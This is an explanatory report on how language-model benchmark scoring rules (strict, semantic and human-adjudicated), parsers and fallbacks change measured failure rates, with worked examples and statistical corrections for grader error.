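# Strict, semantic and adjudicated scoring in language-model benchmarks, and how format requirements change measured failure rates

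## How a response becomes a pass or a fail

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known reference answers, plus code that gives the questions to a model and scores its responses. Researchers usually report the result as a single accuracy or failure rate. That figure depends on the scoring method as well as the model, so the same responses can have different failure rates depending on which of three methods is used. Strict scoring fails a response if the answer is wrong, or if it is right but written in a form the code does not recognise. Semantic scoring tries to fail only wrong answers, and adjudicated scoring has human readers settle the cases that remain in doubt.

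### From question to verdict

The prompt contains the question and usually an output contract, which specifies the form the answer must take, such as a single letter, a JSON object (a standard text format for structured data) or a line beginning "FINAL:". After the model responds, a part of the scoring code called the parser looks for the answer in the response. If the parser extracts an answer, the code compares it with the reference answer and records a pass or a fail. If the parser finds nothing, the code applies a fallback, which may be to mark the item wrong, guess at random or pick the closest option.

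Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, define the scoring rule for multiple-choice items as a function *s* that takes the model's free text and returns either the number of one of the *k* options or ⊥, which stands for abstaining and counts as a wrong answer. The function includes both the parser and the fallback. In their example, a model that reads images was asked whether an industrial part was defective, with the options Yes and No, and replied "The object is a nail." The scorer released with MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, picks the option closest in spelling, which is "Yes", so the item passes. An abstaining scorer fails the same response. A third kind of scorer selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of the text, so the item could pass or fail. A human reader records that the model gave no answer.

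Even a response with a perfectly good answer in it can get lost at several points. The company Hugging Face used to run a public ranking of open models, and its mathematics test had the output contract "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The code extracted the text in the slot, converted it to a symbolic expression and compared that with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists right answers that died at each step. Extraction returned nothing when a model introduced its answer with some other sentence. Conversion failed on intervals, on matrices and on "100%". Comparison rejected "k = 1" where the reference was 1, and 0.333333 where it was 1/3. (Whether that last one deserves a pass is debatable, and somebody has to decide it before the code can.)

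An evaluator can apply more than one rule to the same responses. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, calls the extraction stage a filter. Its documentation page, *Filters*, explains how one task can send the same outputs through several filters and report a separate score for each. One example on the page defines a "strict" filter and a "flexible" one, but the names are misleading. The "strict" filter extracts a run of digits from the response, while the "flexible" one extracts nothing and only ignores upper and lower case in the comparison. If the reference answer is 5, the response "The answer is 5" would pass "strict" and fail "flexible".

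### Three tiers on one question

Names for the scoring tiers vary widely, so this report defines each one. The strict tier gives credit only when the answer is correct and meets the output requirements as the scoring code implements them. The semantic tier gives credit for a correct answer in any form, usually by using tolerant extraction or a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether a response matches the reference. In the adjudicated tier, human readers, or a panel checked against them, settle disputed or ambiguous responses under a written rule. The residual failure rate is the share of all responses that still count as failures after a given tier.

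In an invented example, a model must work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 21:40 and the journey takes 5 hours 35 minutes. The reference answer is 03:15, and the output contract requires a line beginning "FINAL:" with the time on the 24-hour clock. The strict scorer reads only that line and fails any response without one. The semantic scorer takes the first clock time anywhere in the response as the answer. The readers follow a written rule and give credit only if the response commits to a single, correct time.

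| Response | Strict | Semantic | Adjudicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FINAL: 03:15" (right and compliant) | pass | pass | pass |
| "The train gets in at 03:15 the next morning." (right, badly formatted) | fail | pass | pass |
| "03:15, or 02:15 if the clocks go back that night." (ambiguous) | fail | pass | fail |
| "FINAL: 02:15" (wrong) | fail | fail | fail |
| Residual failure rate | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

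The strict scorer under-credits the badly formatted response by marking a right answer wrong. The semantic scorer over-credits the ambiguous response, marking it correct although it did not give the right answer under the readers' rule. That response would have failed if the extractor had kept the last time instead of the first. Tolerant extraction can also under-credit, since a search for digits would miss an answer written as "a quarter past three in the morning". This is the main reason evaluators turn to model judges. The adjudicated verdict also depends on an assumption. Another team might reasonably credit the response for its first time, on the grounds that the question never mentioned a clock change.

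The same kind of choice appears in real scoring code. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, and two open-source training toolkits, XTuner and Oumi, each have a strict and a flexible method for reading answers to it. XTuner's strict method requires four hash signs followed by the number. Its flexible method takes the last number it finds, so a correct solution that ends with a remark about some other quantity is marked wrong. In Oumi's code, a comment beside the strict method reads "this also tests the formatting of the model".

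The phrase "as the scoring code reads it" matters in the definition of the strict tier because a written contract can be much stricter than the code that enforces it. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models drive particle-physics software, includes tasks that require structured output, and its scorers extract a JSON object from the response before checking it. In an audited subset, only 20 of 72 passes would still pass if the scorers required JSON with nothing around it. The benchmark's other condition requires the software's native syntax, and the response is scored verbatim. The structured condition is therefore scored more leniently, and *HEPToolBench 1.2* acknowledges that this favours structured output when the two are compared.

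### Why exact matching became the default

Human judgement came first. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began testing question-answering systems in 1999. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes how two assessors independently judged every response to a factual question and a staff member settled disagreements, a procedure that would count as full adjudication today. One of the four verdicts, "not exact", covered a response that contained a right and supported answer but ran on too long or left a piece out. Accuracy counted only responses judged "correct", so "not exact" responses were scored as failures along with wrong answers.

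This was a lot of reading. The 2004 round had 63 runs and 230 factual questions, which makes up to about 14,500 responses with two readers each. Nor could later researchers simply reuse the judgements. As TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains, different systems seldom return exactly the same string, and software has great difficulty telling whether a small difference matters. TREC offered text patterns for accepted answers as a partial remedy. (TREC also reported "strict" and "lenient" scores on the same responses from 2000 onward, but there the distinction was whether the cited document supported the answer. It had nothing to do with format.)

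Some benchmarks make scoring easier by restricting what an answer can be. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a segment of the passage, and the paper lists easier evaluation as one benefit of this constraint. Its exact-match metric is the percentage of predictions that equal any one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Its F1 metric gives partial credit for overlapping words. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. It limits answers to text segments, numbers and dates, also to keep evaluation easy, and reuses SQuAD's exact-match code.

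Exact matching takes very little computation and returns the same verdict every time. It also suited the systems of the period, which in SQuAD had to select a segment of the passage and so had little opportunity to violate the required format. But even on SQuAD, it was never a clean measure of correctness. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer to each question against the others, people reached only 77.0% on exact match, against 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact matching therefore failed 23% of the human answers, even though the readers mostly agreed with one another.

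### What free text and reasoning changed

A model that writes out its answer can phrase a correct one in many ways, and it can keep writing afterwards. When Hugging Face added DROP to its ranking with the original scoring rules, the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* attributes some of the low scores to the routine that normalized numbers. If a model wrote the correct "10" followed by a line break and more text, the routine failed to treat the 10 as a number, so it no longer matched the reference. Stronger models also lost points because they imitated the examples in their prompt. After answering, they went on to write a plausible next question, and the extra words lowered their scores. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

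Other evaluations had the same problem. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) used human judges to assess models' answers and found that exact match severely underestimated accuracy, mostly because the models phrased correct answers in different ways. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of a model that calculates a dividend correctly but writes "19,000 crore" where the reference has "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). Plain string matching scores this the same as a wrong answer.

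When a model reasons before answering, the parser may find too many answers. Hasan and Lwowski ran a reasoning model on MMAD, and every response contained a readable option letter, so the fallback never ran. But the model's reasoning repeated the list of options before settling on one. Of the thirteen scoring scripts released with MMAD, eleven keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. On identical outputs, keeping the last gives an accuracy of 0.784 and keeping the first gives 0.689.

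A benchmark can use a language model to compare each free-form answer with the reference instead of searching for a fixed string. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that this method measures what models can generate much more accurately than multiple choice does, using human grading as one of the standards for comparison.

### Scoring effects and generation effects

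Format requirements can change a measured failure rate in two ways, which call for different remedies. A scoring effect is a change in measured failures when the responses stay the same and only the scoring rule changes. A generation effect is a change in the model's answers when it has to produce a different output format. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the ten national and regional members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes a closely related distinction between evaluating outputs (criteria, rubrics and graders) and generating them (prompt format and model settings). It recommends keeping the evaluation of outputs comparable in every case and choosing how far to standardise generation based on the purpose of the test.

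Researchers detect a scoring effect by storing a model's responses and scoring them again under another rule, so any difference in score must come from the rule. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which studies how a fine-tuning method affects a model's existing skills, reports a large difference on a task of extracting fields from documents. One version of a model scored 0.550 under strict string matching and 0.981 when the scorer treated variants such as "Item 1" and "1" as equal.

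Rescoring cannot show whether the model would have answered differently under another format requirement. To test that, researchers have to change the prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. They also need human readers, or at least a rule that parses both formats equally well. Otherwise, a parser that is more accurate on one format will produce a difference in scores that looks like a difference in the model's answers.

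Repairs to a benchmark often change both which answers get credit and which answers models give. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, marked answers such as "the entire limb" wrong because the key read "entire_limb". Its developers added an explicit list of options to nine affected items and reran every model on them, still with exact matching. On those items, the number of model–item pairs that were wrong under both of the benchmark's test conditions fell from 107 to 16. Much of that drop is surely due to right answers getting credit, but a list of options can also help a model find an answer it would not have produced unaided. Having people read the old responses would have separated these two effects, which the before-and-after figures cannot do.

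### "Semantic" names an aim

A semantic score is supposed to reflect meaning, but it comes from an extraction rule or a model judge, either of which can be wrong. For this reason, Pall, who used a model judge to rescore responses to a benchmark on Indian financial regulation, calls the result "judge-only" accuracy rather than "semantic" or "corrected" accuracy. The International Network tells evaluators to check a judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample, and to read transcripts of failed runs, which may reveal formatting errors that averages don't show.

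Other authors use "semantic" differently. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports a "semantic accuracy" that fails any output its parser cannot read, even if the content is correct. Only its extraction task has a rule for accepting equivalent forms. On the other two tasks, a readable output that misses the strict match is counted as a "semantic error". By this report's definitions, "semantic accuracy" is a strict tier with one tolerance added.

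Pall does not regard the strict score as a mistake. If a company feeds a model's output into software that accepts only one format, a correct answer in the wrong format fails, and the strict score accurately measures how the model performs in that deployment. But it doesn't show whether the model understood the regulation.

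## The arithmetic of failure rates under each tier

A strict failure rate counts both wrong answers and format failures. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to count unreadable responses separately from readable wrong ones.

### Compliance and accuracy

Gusicuma and Freitas (2026), in *MechReasoner*, do this for a benchmark of 1,120 questions about how physical devices behave. They sort every response into one of four outcomes. It can be correct, or it can be a semantic failure (the scorer accepts the answer, but it differs from the reference), a protocol failure (the response is empty or the scorer cannot parse it) or an infrastructure failure (a timeout or similar fault prevents the comparison). The counts give four ratios:

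- coverage = responses without an infrastructure failure ÷ all responses
- compliance = accepted answers ÷ responses without an infrastructure failure
- accuracy among accepted answers = correct answers ÷ accepted answers
- end-to-end accuracy = correct answers ÷ all responses

End-to-end accuracy is the product of coverage, compliance and accuracy among accepted answers, because the intermediate counts cancel. For example, GPT-5.5 answered 136 questions about whether a described sequence of events was physically possible. It had no infrastructure failures and six protocol failures, so coverage was 100% and compliance was 95.6%. Accuracy among accepted answers was 37.7%, so end-to-end accuracy was 36.0%.

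Gusicuma and Freitas use "semantic accuracy" to mean accuracy among accepted answers, which differs from accuracy under the semantic tier. Their measure excludes the six unreadable responses, whereas a semantic scorer would keep all 136 responses and try to read those six. Semantic-tier accuracy could then be anywhere from 36.0%, if none of the six contained a right answer, to 40.4%, if all of them did. Excluding the six amounts to assuming they would have been right as often as the rest.

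That assumption can change a ranking. Of the nine models in the study, GPT-4.1 had 24 protocol failures and Qwen3-30B had 441. The published percentages imply that GPT-4.1 got 58 questions right and Qwen3-30B got 45, so GPT-4.1 leads on end-to-end accuracy by 5.2% to 4.0%. Qwen3-30B leads among accepted answers by 6.6% to 5.3% (assuming that infrastructure failures were negligible for both), but only because this measure excludes its 441 protocol failures from the denominator.

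*ModelEquivBench* (2026), which tests language models' mathematical formulations of optimization problems, has a similar case. Its checking software reached a decision on 53.0% of the Qwen candidates that had survived the earlier stages, against 41.2% for GPT. But out of all 346 attempts, it reached a decision on 87 for Qwen and 114 for GPT. *ModelEquivBench* does not name an overall winner from the conditional rates, because each model's denominator excludes a different set of candidates lost at earlier stages. *Probability Contracts* (2026), which includes a test where one model produced only 59 valid JSON outputs, likewise labels averages over valid outputs "conditional summaries, not full-population accuracy estimates".

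### One set of 1,000 responses

The same responses can have different failure rates under different tiers. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 880 pass the strict scorer and 120 fail.

| Group | Responses | In the required format? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict passes | 880 | yes |
| Right but misformatted | 70 | no |
| Ambiguous | 15 | no |
| No answer | 10 | no |
| Wrong, correctly formatted | 20 | yes |
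| Wrong and misformatted | 5 | no |

Suppose the semantic scorer reads every misformatted answer correctly but fails all 15 ambiguous responses, and human readers then accept 9 of those 15.

| Method | Failures | Responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 + 15 + 10 + 25 = 120 | 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Semantic | 15 + 10 + 25 = 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Adjudicated | 6 + 10 + 25 = 41 | 1,000 | 4.1% |
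| Dropping non-compliant responses | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |

The 2.2% is calculated over only the compliant responses, so it is not a residual failure rate for the full set. In Gusicuma and Freitas's terms, compliance is 90% and accuracy among accepted answers is 97.8%, which multiply to the strict pass rate of 88%. Dropping the 100 non-compliant responses removes 79 that the readers would credit, but also 21 real failures, more than half of the 41 in the adjudicated count.

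The adjudicated figure still counts all 880 strict passes as correct. Some may be wrong because the answer key has an error, or because a fallback happens to pick the reference answer, as when the MMAD scorer turned "The object is a nail" into "Yes". Suppose the readers check a random 200 of the strict passes and find 2 wrong. At that rate, about 9 of the 880 are wrong, which raises the adjudicated count from 41 to about 50 and the rate to about 5.0%. (The match with the semantic figure is a coincidence, since the two counts include different responses.) But the sample is small. A 95% interval for the share of wrong passes runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the adjudicated failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.3% to 7.2%.

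### Why rechecking only failures lowers the rate

Readers who see only the 120 strict failures can overturn fails but not passes, so the failure rate can only fall or stay the same, regardless of how accurately they judge.

Medical statisticians call the equivalent practice discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it in its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. In the guidance's example, a laboratory gives 220 people both a new test and an imperfect older one, then gives a definitive test to only the 9 people on whom the two disagree. Revising the results accordingly raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agree, and the laboratory misses those errors because it doesn't retest those people. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip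 would improve apparent agreement. Flipping a coin for each of the 120 strict failures in the invented example would cut the failure rate from 12% to about 6%.

The FDA's remedy is to apply the definitive test to at least some of the cases where the results agree. For a benchmark, that means having people read a sample of the passing answers. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a later review of laboratory medicine, also uses discrepant testing as an example of how bias enters a study.

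A one-way check is still useful for measuring under-credit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to grade 58,752 responses to questions that are easy for people. A different model then reviewed the 5,552 responses graded wrong and flagged only 3%, or about 170, as possibly correct. This suggests that the judge rarely rejected right answers, but the review didn't check the roughly 53,000 passes for wrong ones. If 1% of those passes were wrong, they would add about 530 failures, roughly three times as many as the review could remove.

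### Counting ambiguous cases both ways

An evaluator who cannot settle the ambiguous cases can still report a range. In the invented example, the failure rate runs from 3.5% if all 15 count as passes to 5.0% if all 15 count as failures. The FDA suggests this approach as one option for equivocal test results, and warns that discarding them will probably bias the estimate. Discarding the 15 here would leave 35 failures in 985 responses, or 3.6%, which is close to the bottom of the range. The same will happen on any benchmark where failures are rare.

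The range covers only the uncertainty about those 15 responses. If about 9 of the responses that passed strict scoring are also wrong, the range rises to 4.4–5.9%. It also excludes sampling error, which shrinks as the benchmark grows. The width of the range depends instead on how often responses are ambiguous.

A range between two scoring rules is harder to interpret. Hasan and Lwowski scored Pixtral-12B on MMAD with two rules for unreadable responses. Its failure rate was 34.4% when the scorer picked the closest option and 55.6% when the scorer marked those responses wrong. They call this spread a "policy-sensitivity interval" and say that it does not bound adjudicated accuracy. Both rules can misscore the same response, and on a medical benchmark one model scored lower under the closest-option rule than under the rule that marks unreadable responses wrong.

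### How grader error changes the measured rate

Any grader, from strict code to a model judge, can over-credit some responses and under-credit others. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *a* the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. Wrong answers make up a share *f* of the responses, and the grader fails 1 − *a* of them. Right answers make up the remaining 1 − *f*, and the grader fails *b* of them. The measured failure rate *q* is the sum:

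*q* = *f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*)*b*

Solving for *f* gives the correction:

*f* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a model judge, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it directly for a failure rate.

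A strict scorer that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 3% of right ones over their format has *a* = 0 and *b* = 3%. It would report a true failure rate of 30% as 32.1%, which hardly matters, but it would more than double a true rate of 2%, to 4.9%. A perfect model would still appear to fail 3% of the time. Progress is also harder to see, because halving true failures from 2% to 1% would only lower the measured rate from 4.9% to 4.0%.

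Format errors therefore matter most on nearly solved benchmarks, where most answers are right and can be wrongly rejected. For example, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a review of the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored in HELM, a suite of benchmarks. A language model flagged problems and people checked them, finding faults in about 30 questions. Grading issues accounted for 93.3% of these faults, and incorrect answer keys for only 3.3%.

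Accepting wrong answers lowers the measured failure rate, while rejecting right ones raises it, so the net error depends on how good the model is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates failures when the true failure rate is below 25% and understates them when it is above. If a judge accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the crossover is at *b*/(*a* + *b*). Moving from strict to semantic scoring usually lowers *b* but may raise *a*, which is worthwhile on an easy benchmark but can make the measured rate less accurate on a hard one.

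### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, a measure of grader quality called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that rejects right and wrong answers equally often. As J approaches 0, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result, and at 0 the verdicts contain no information about whether answers are right.

The correction also needs values of *a* and *b* that apply to the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can estimate them on a set with a different share of wrong answers, as long as the judge treats right and wrong answers the same way in both sets. This result does not by itself justify using one pair of values for every model.

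*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that shortcut on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both models with shared error rates increased Qwen's false lead to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from Qwen ahead by 63.5 points to Gemma ahead by 52.8. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

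Checking that the judge's quality is similar for both models helps, but the shared correction can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

Scoring code can have the same problem. On a sample of medical questions that Hasan and Lwowski adjudicated, one benchmark's scorer wrongly failed 31% of responses from Llama-3.2-11B and 4% of those from Pixtral-12B, so no single value of *b* could correct both models' scores. Even when *a* and *b* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is only J times the true gap, so a poor grader makes models look more alike than they are.

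A scorer's error rate can also differ between prompts given to the same model. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (here, a combined measure of missed claims and false alarms) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. The samples were too small to establish that these rates differed. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, according to the scorer. Using reference labels from another language model, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

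The other common problem is a small calibration sample. Suppose an evaluator measures 4.9% failures and estimates *b* by checking 100 right answers, of which the grader rejected 3. The 95% interval for *b* runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%, so the corrected failure rate could be as high as 4.0% or could be negative, which is impossible. Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labelled responses per prompt, which changed the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the matched cases directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

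Having people grade a random sample of responses is sometimes better than correcting the judge's failure rate. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge is right 97% of the time on both right and wrong answers, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the true failure rate is between about 3.4% and 96.6%, even if the judge can grade unlimited responses. A benchmark with a true failure rate of 2% falls outside that range. So on nearly solved benchmarks, where grader error distorts the result most, human labels are often more useful as direct measurements than as calibration data.

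### Comparing tiers on the same responses

Different tiers score the same responses, so their failure rates are positively correlated. A test that treats the rates as independent overstates the uncertainty in the gap between them. When two models answer the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. The same method works for two tiers.

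In the invented example, the semantic rate is 5.0% and the adjudicated rate is 4.1%, a gap of 0.9 points. A paired calculation gives a standard error of 0.30 points, because the tiers agree on 991 of the 1,000 responses and differ only on the 9 that the readers accepted. An unpaired calculation gives 0.93 points, which makes the gap look like noise.

McNemar's test is designed for paired pass–fail results like these. It uses only the responses on which the two tiers disagree. If *x* responses fail only under one tier and *y* fail only under the other, the test statistic is (|*x* − *y*| − 1)² / (*x* + *y*). *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare two scoring methods for one model. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version, meant for small counts, to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. The exact version gives the probability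 that fair coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, which is about 0.4% for a split of 9 to 0.

That small probability is weaker evidence than it seems, because if readers see only failures, *y* is zero by design and almost any recheck will produce a significant result. Overturning 60 of the 120 strict failures by coin flip would easily be significant. The test is informative about a scorer only when verdicts can change in both directions, for instance when a model judge rescores all 1,000 responses, including passes. To test whether strict scoring penalises one model more than another, an evaluator can calculate each model's change in score between tiers on each question, subtract one model's change from the other's, and apply Miller's paired standard error to the differences.

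Standard errors also need to account for related questions. Many DROP questions share a passage, and Miller found that adjusting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Scoring five models under three tiers gives 15 sets of scores and 105 possible pairs to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that uncorrected pairwise tests can produce unstable rankings, and proposes fitting one statistical model to all the scores.

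## What released scoring code does with answers it cannot read

How a scoring script treats a badly formatted answer depends on its parser and its fallback. To measure the effect of both, Hasan and Lwowski scored responses from five small open models with the released code of eight published benchmarks that ask questions about images. They then changed only the fallback and rescored the same responses.

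### What each fallback does

MMAD's code turned the reply "The object is a nail" into "Yes". It passed the reply and the options to a function that ranks strings by the characters they share. The function chose "Yes" because that option has two letters in common with the reply, in the same order, and "No" has only one. The function can reject weak matches, but MMAD sets its threshold to zero, so it always returns an option. The code for two medical benchmarks, OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA, also picks the closest option with no threshold.

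When the released scoring code for MMMU (university-level questions) and ScienceQA (school science) cannot read an answer, it picks an option at random, which would mark about half of unreadable replies to yes/no questions correct. The code for POPE (questions about whether an object is in a picture) records "yes", and the code for MathVision (mathematics problems) marks the reply wrong. The code for MathVista (also mathematics) picks the closest option, but only after a language model has tried to extract the answer from the response.

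Likelihood scoring picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a reply, so it needs no parser or fallback. Evaluators can also exclude unreadable responses from the score, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does. Only 71 of that study's 102,048 responses were unreadable, so excluding them made almost no difference.

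The table shows Hasan and Lwowski's results for each benchmark as a range across the five models. The last column shows how much accuracy the released fallback adds compared with marking every unreadable response wrong.

| Benchmark | Fallback in the released code | Non-compliance rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | closest option | 0–37% | 0–22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | closest option | 1–39% | 0.5–8.3 |
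| PMC-VQA | closest option | 0–61% | 0–9.7 |
| MMMU | random option | 4–27% | 0.7–8.7 |
| ScienceQA | random option | 7–84% | 2.7–30.3 |
| POPE | "yes" | 0–5% | 0–2.5 |
| MathVista | model extraction, then closest option | 1–4% | 0.4–1.7 |
| MathVision | mark wrong | 54–69% | 0 |

On MMAD, the closest-option rule raised Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy from 52.2% to 74.1% and Pixtral-12B's by 21.2 points. The other three models always gave a letter, so the rule never ran on their answers. Testing the scorer on only those three would not have revealed the rule's effect.

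Pixtral gave no readable letter on 489 of the 1,670 questions, and the spelling-comparison rule credited about 72% of those replies. A coin flip would have credited about half. Hasan and Lwowski attribute the difference to the rule repeatedly picking the same option, such as "Yes", which is also more often the right answer. Human readers confirmed that most of the unreadable replies they checked never committed to an option.

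Random choice favors no option, and each guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. Gemma-4-E4B's non-compliance rate on MMMU was 27%, close to Pixtral's 29% on MMAD, but the random fallback added only 4.0 points. The non-compliance rate alone therefore does not show how far a score is off, because two benchmarks with similar rates can differ fivefold in the credit they give to unreadable answers.

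MMAD's prompt explicitly tells the model to answer directly with the option's letter, but Pixtral once replied "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The 16-token limit on replies (a token is a word or part of a word) doesn't fully explain the fallback's effect, because when the limit was raised to 64, the fallback still added 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1 for Llama.

Hasan and Lwowski slightly overstate the case when they call these fallbacks unreported, since *MMMU* (2023) states that its code selects an option at random when a multiple-choice response contains no valid answer. But none of the eight papers reports how much accuracy its fallback contributes.

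Text-only benchmarks use the same methods. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, notes that the evaluation code for MMLU-Pro picks a random letter if its earlier patterns fail to find an answer. For most models in that study, the first pattern matched more than 95% of responses, so later fallbacks would seldom run.

### Marking unreadable answers wrong

MathVision had the highest average non-compliance rate of the eight benchmarks, about 60%. Its fallback necessarily added nothing, because Hasan and Lwowski use MathVision's own rule as the baseline. This result shows that MathVision gives no credit for guesses, but some of the responses it marks wrong may still contain right answers.

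Marking unreadable answers wrong can lower a score by a very large amount. *Learning to Look* (2026) tested a pretrained vision model on MMMU with VLMEvalKit, a public evaluation toolkit. When run without a model judge, the toolkit marks a multiple-choice response wrong if it cannot extract an answer. The model scored 8.9%, largely because the parser could not read its step-by-step responses. The researchers applied a longer series of extraction rules to the saved outputs, still marking unresolved responses wrong, and the score rose to 55.1%.

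The first score was far below the 22.1% that *MMMU* reports for random choice on its validation questions. A multiple-choice score well below chance is a warning that the parser is failing, because random guessing should score higher. A random fallback removes that warning by raising the score towards chance.

Better extraction helps more than a different fallback. When Hasan and Lwowski applied MathVista's closest-option rule directly to raw responses, it appeared to add about 10 points. When they first ran the benchmark's usual extraction step, reproduced with a local model, the rule added only 0.9 points.

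Likelihood scoring can also bias results. On OmniMedVQA, Llama gave the highest probability to the letter "A" on 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was right on only 29% of them. Its accuracy was 40.3% under likelihood scoring and 56.5% under the closest-option rule, because its preference for "A" masked much of what it knew about the questions.

Published scores under one benchmark name can come from either likelihoods or generated text. Lyu (2026) notes in *Same Answer, New Box* that the default MMLU task in the lm-evaluation-harness uses likelihoods and reads no generated text. To use the version that reads text, an evaluator has to select it by name. The harness's default MMLU-Pro task, by contrast, generates text and extracts an answer. Likelihood scores also depend on which accuracy is reported, since the harness's *Scoring & Metrics* lists two defaults for multiple-choice tasks, one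 of which adjusts for option length.

### When the parser misses or misreads an answer

A fallback runs only after the parser has failed, and the parser's own errors can be larger than the fallback's. ScienceQA's parser accepts only the form "The answer is X." but the models mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." It failed on 507 of Llama's responses, 460 of which used the brackets. Hasan and Lwowski changed the parser to accept both forms and marked responses it still couldn't parse as wrong. Llama's accuracy on the same outputs rose from 44.8% to 74.3%.

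Random guessing contributed 30.3 points of the original 44.8%. Without those guesses, Llama would have scored about 14.5%, so the fallback hid roughly half of the parser's error. Hasan and Lwowski exclude ScienceQA from their headline result because a different prompt could have made the models use the accepted form more often.

PMC-VQA has a different fault. Its code compares every response with the options, even when the parser has already read a letter, and the comparison can override that letter. On 153 of 600 questions, the code replaced a correct letter from Llama with another option. It also changed some wrong letters to right ones, so overriding lowered Llama's score by a net 21.0 points. Using the comparison as a fallback, when the parser found no letter, added 2.0 points, which left Llama 19.0 points below the score from a simple reading of its letters. For Pixtral, overriding removed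 2.2 points and the fallback added 9.7. The official scorer therefore shifted the gap between the two models by about 26 points in Pixtral's favour.

Even a model that always follows the output contract can get the wrong score. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the reasoning model that repeated MMAD's options before answering, had a non-compliance rate of zero, but it scored 9.5 points lower (95% interval 6.4 to 13.1) when the script kept the first matching letter instead of the last. In the 1,666 responses that could be compared, the last letter always matched the stated answer, while the first differed from it in 15.9%.

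A non-compliance rate of zero therefore shows that the fallback never ran, but not that the parser read the right part of the response. MMMU's code searches the whole response, whereas the code for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". According to Hasan and Lwowski, neither paper mentions the difference.

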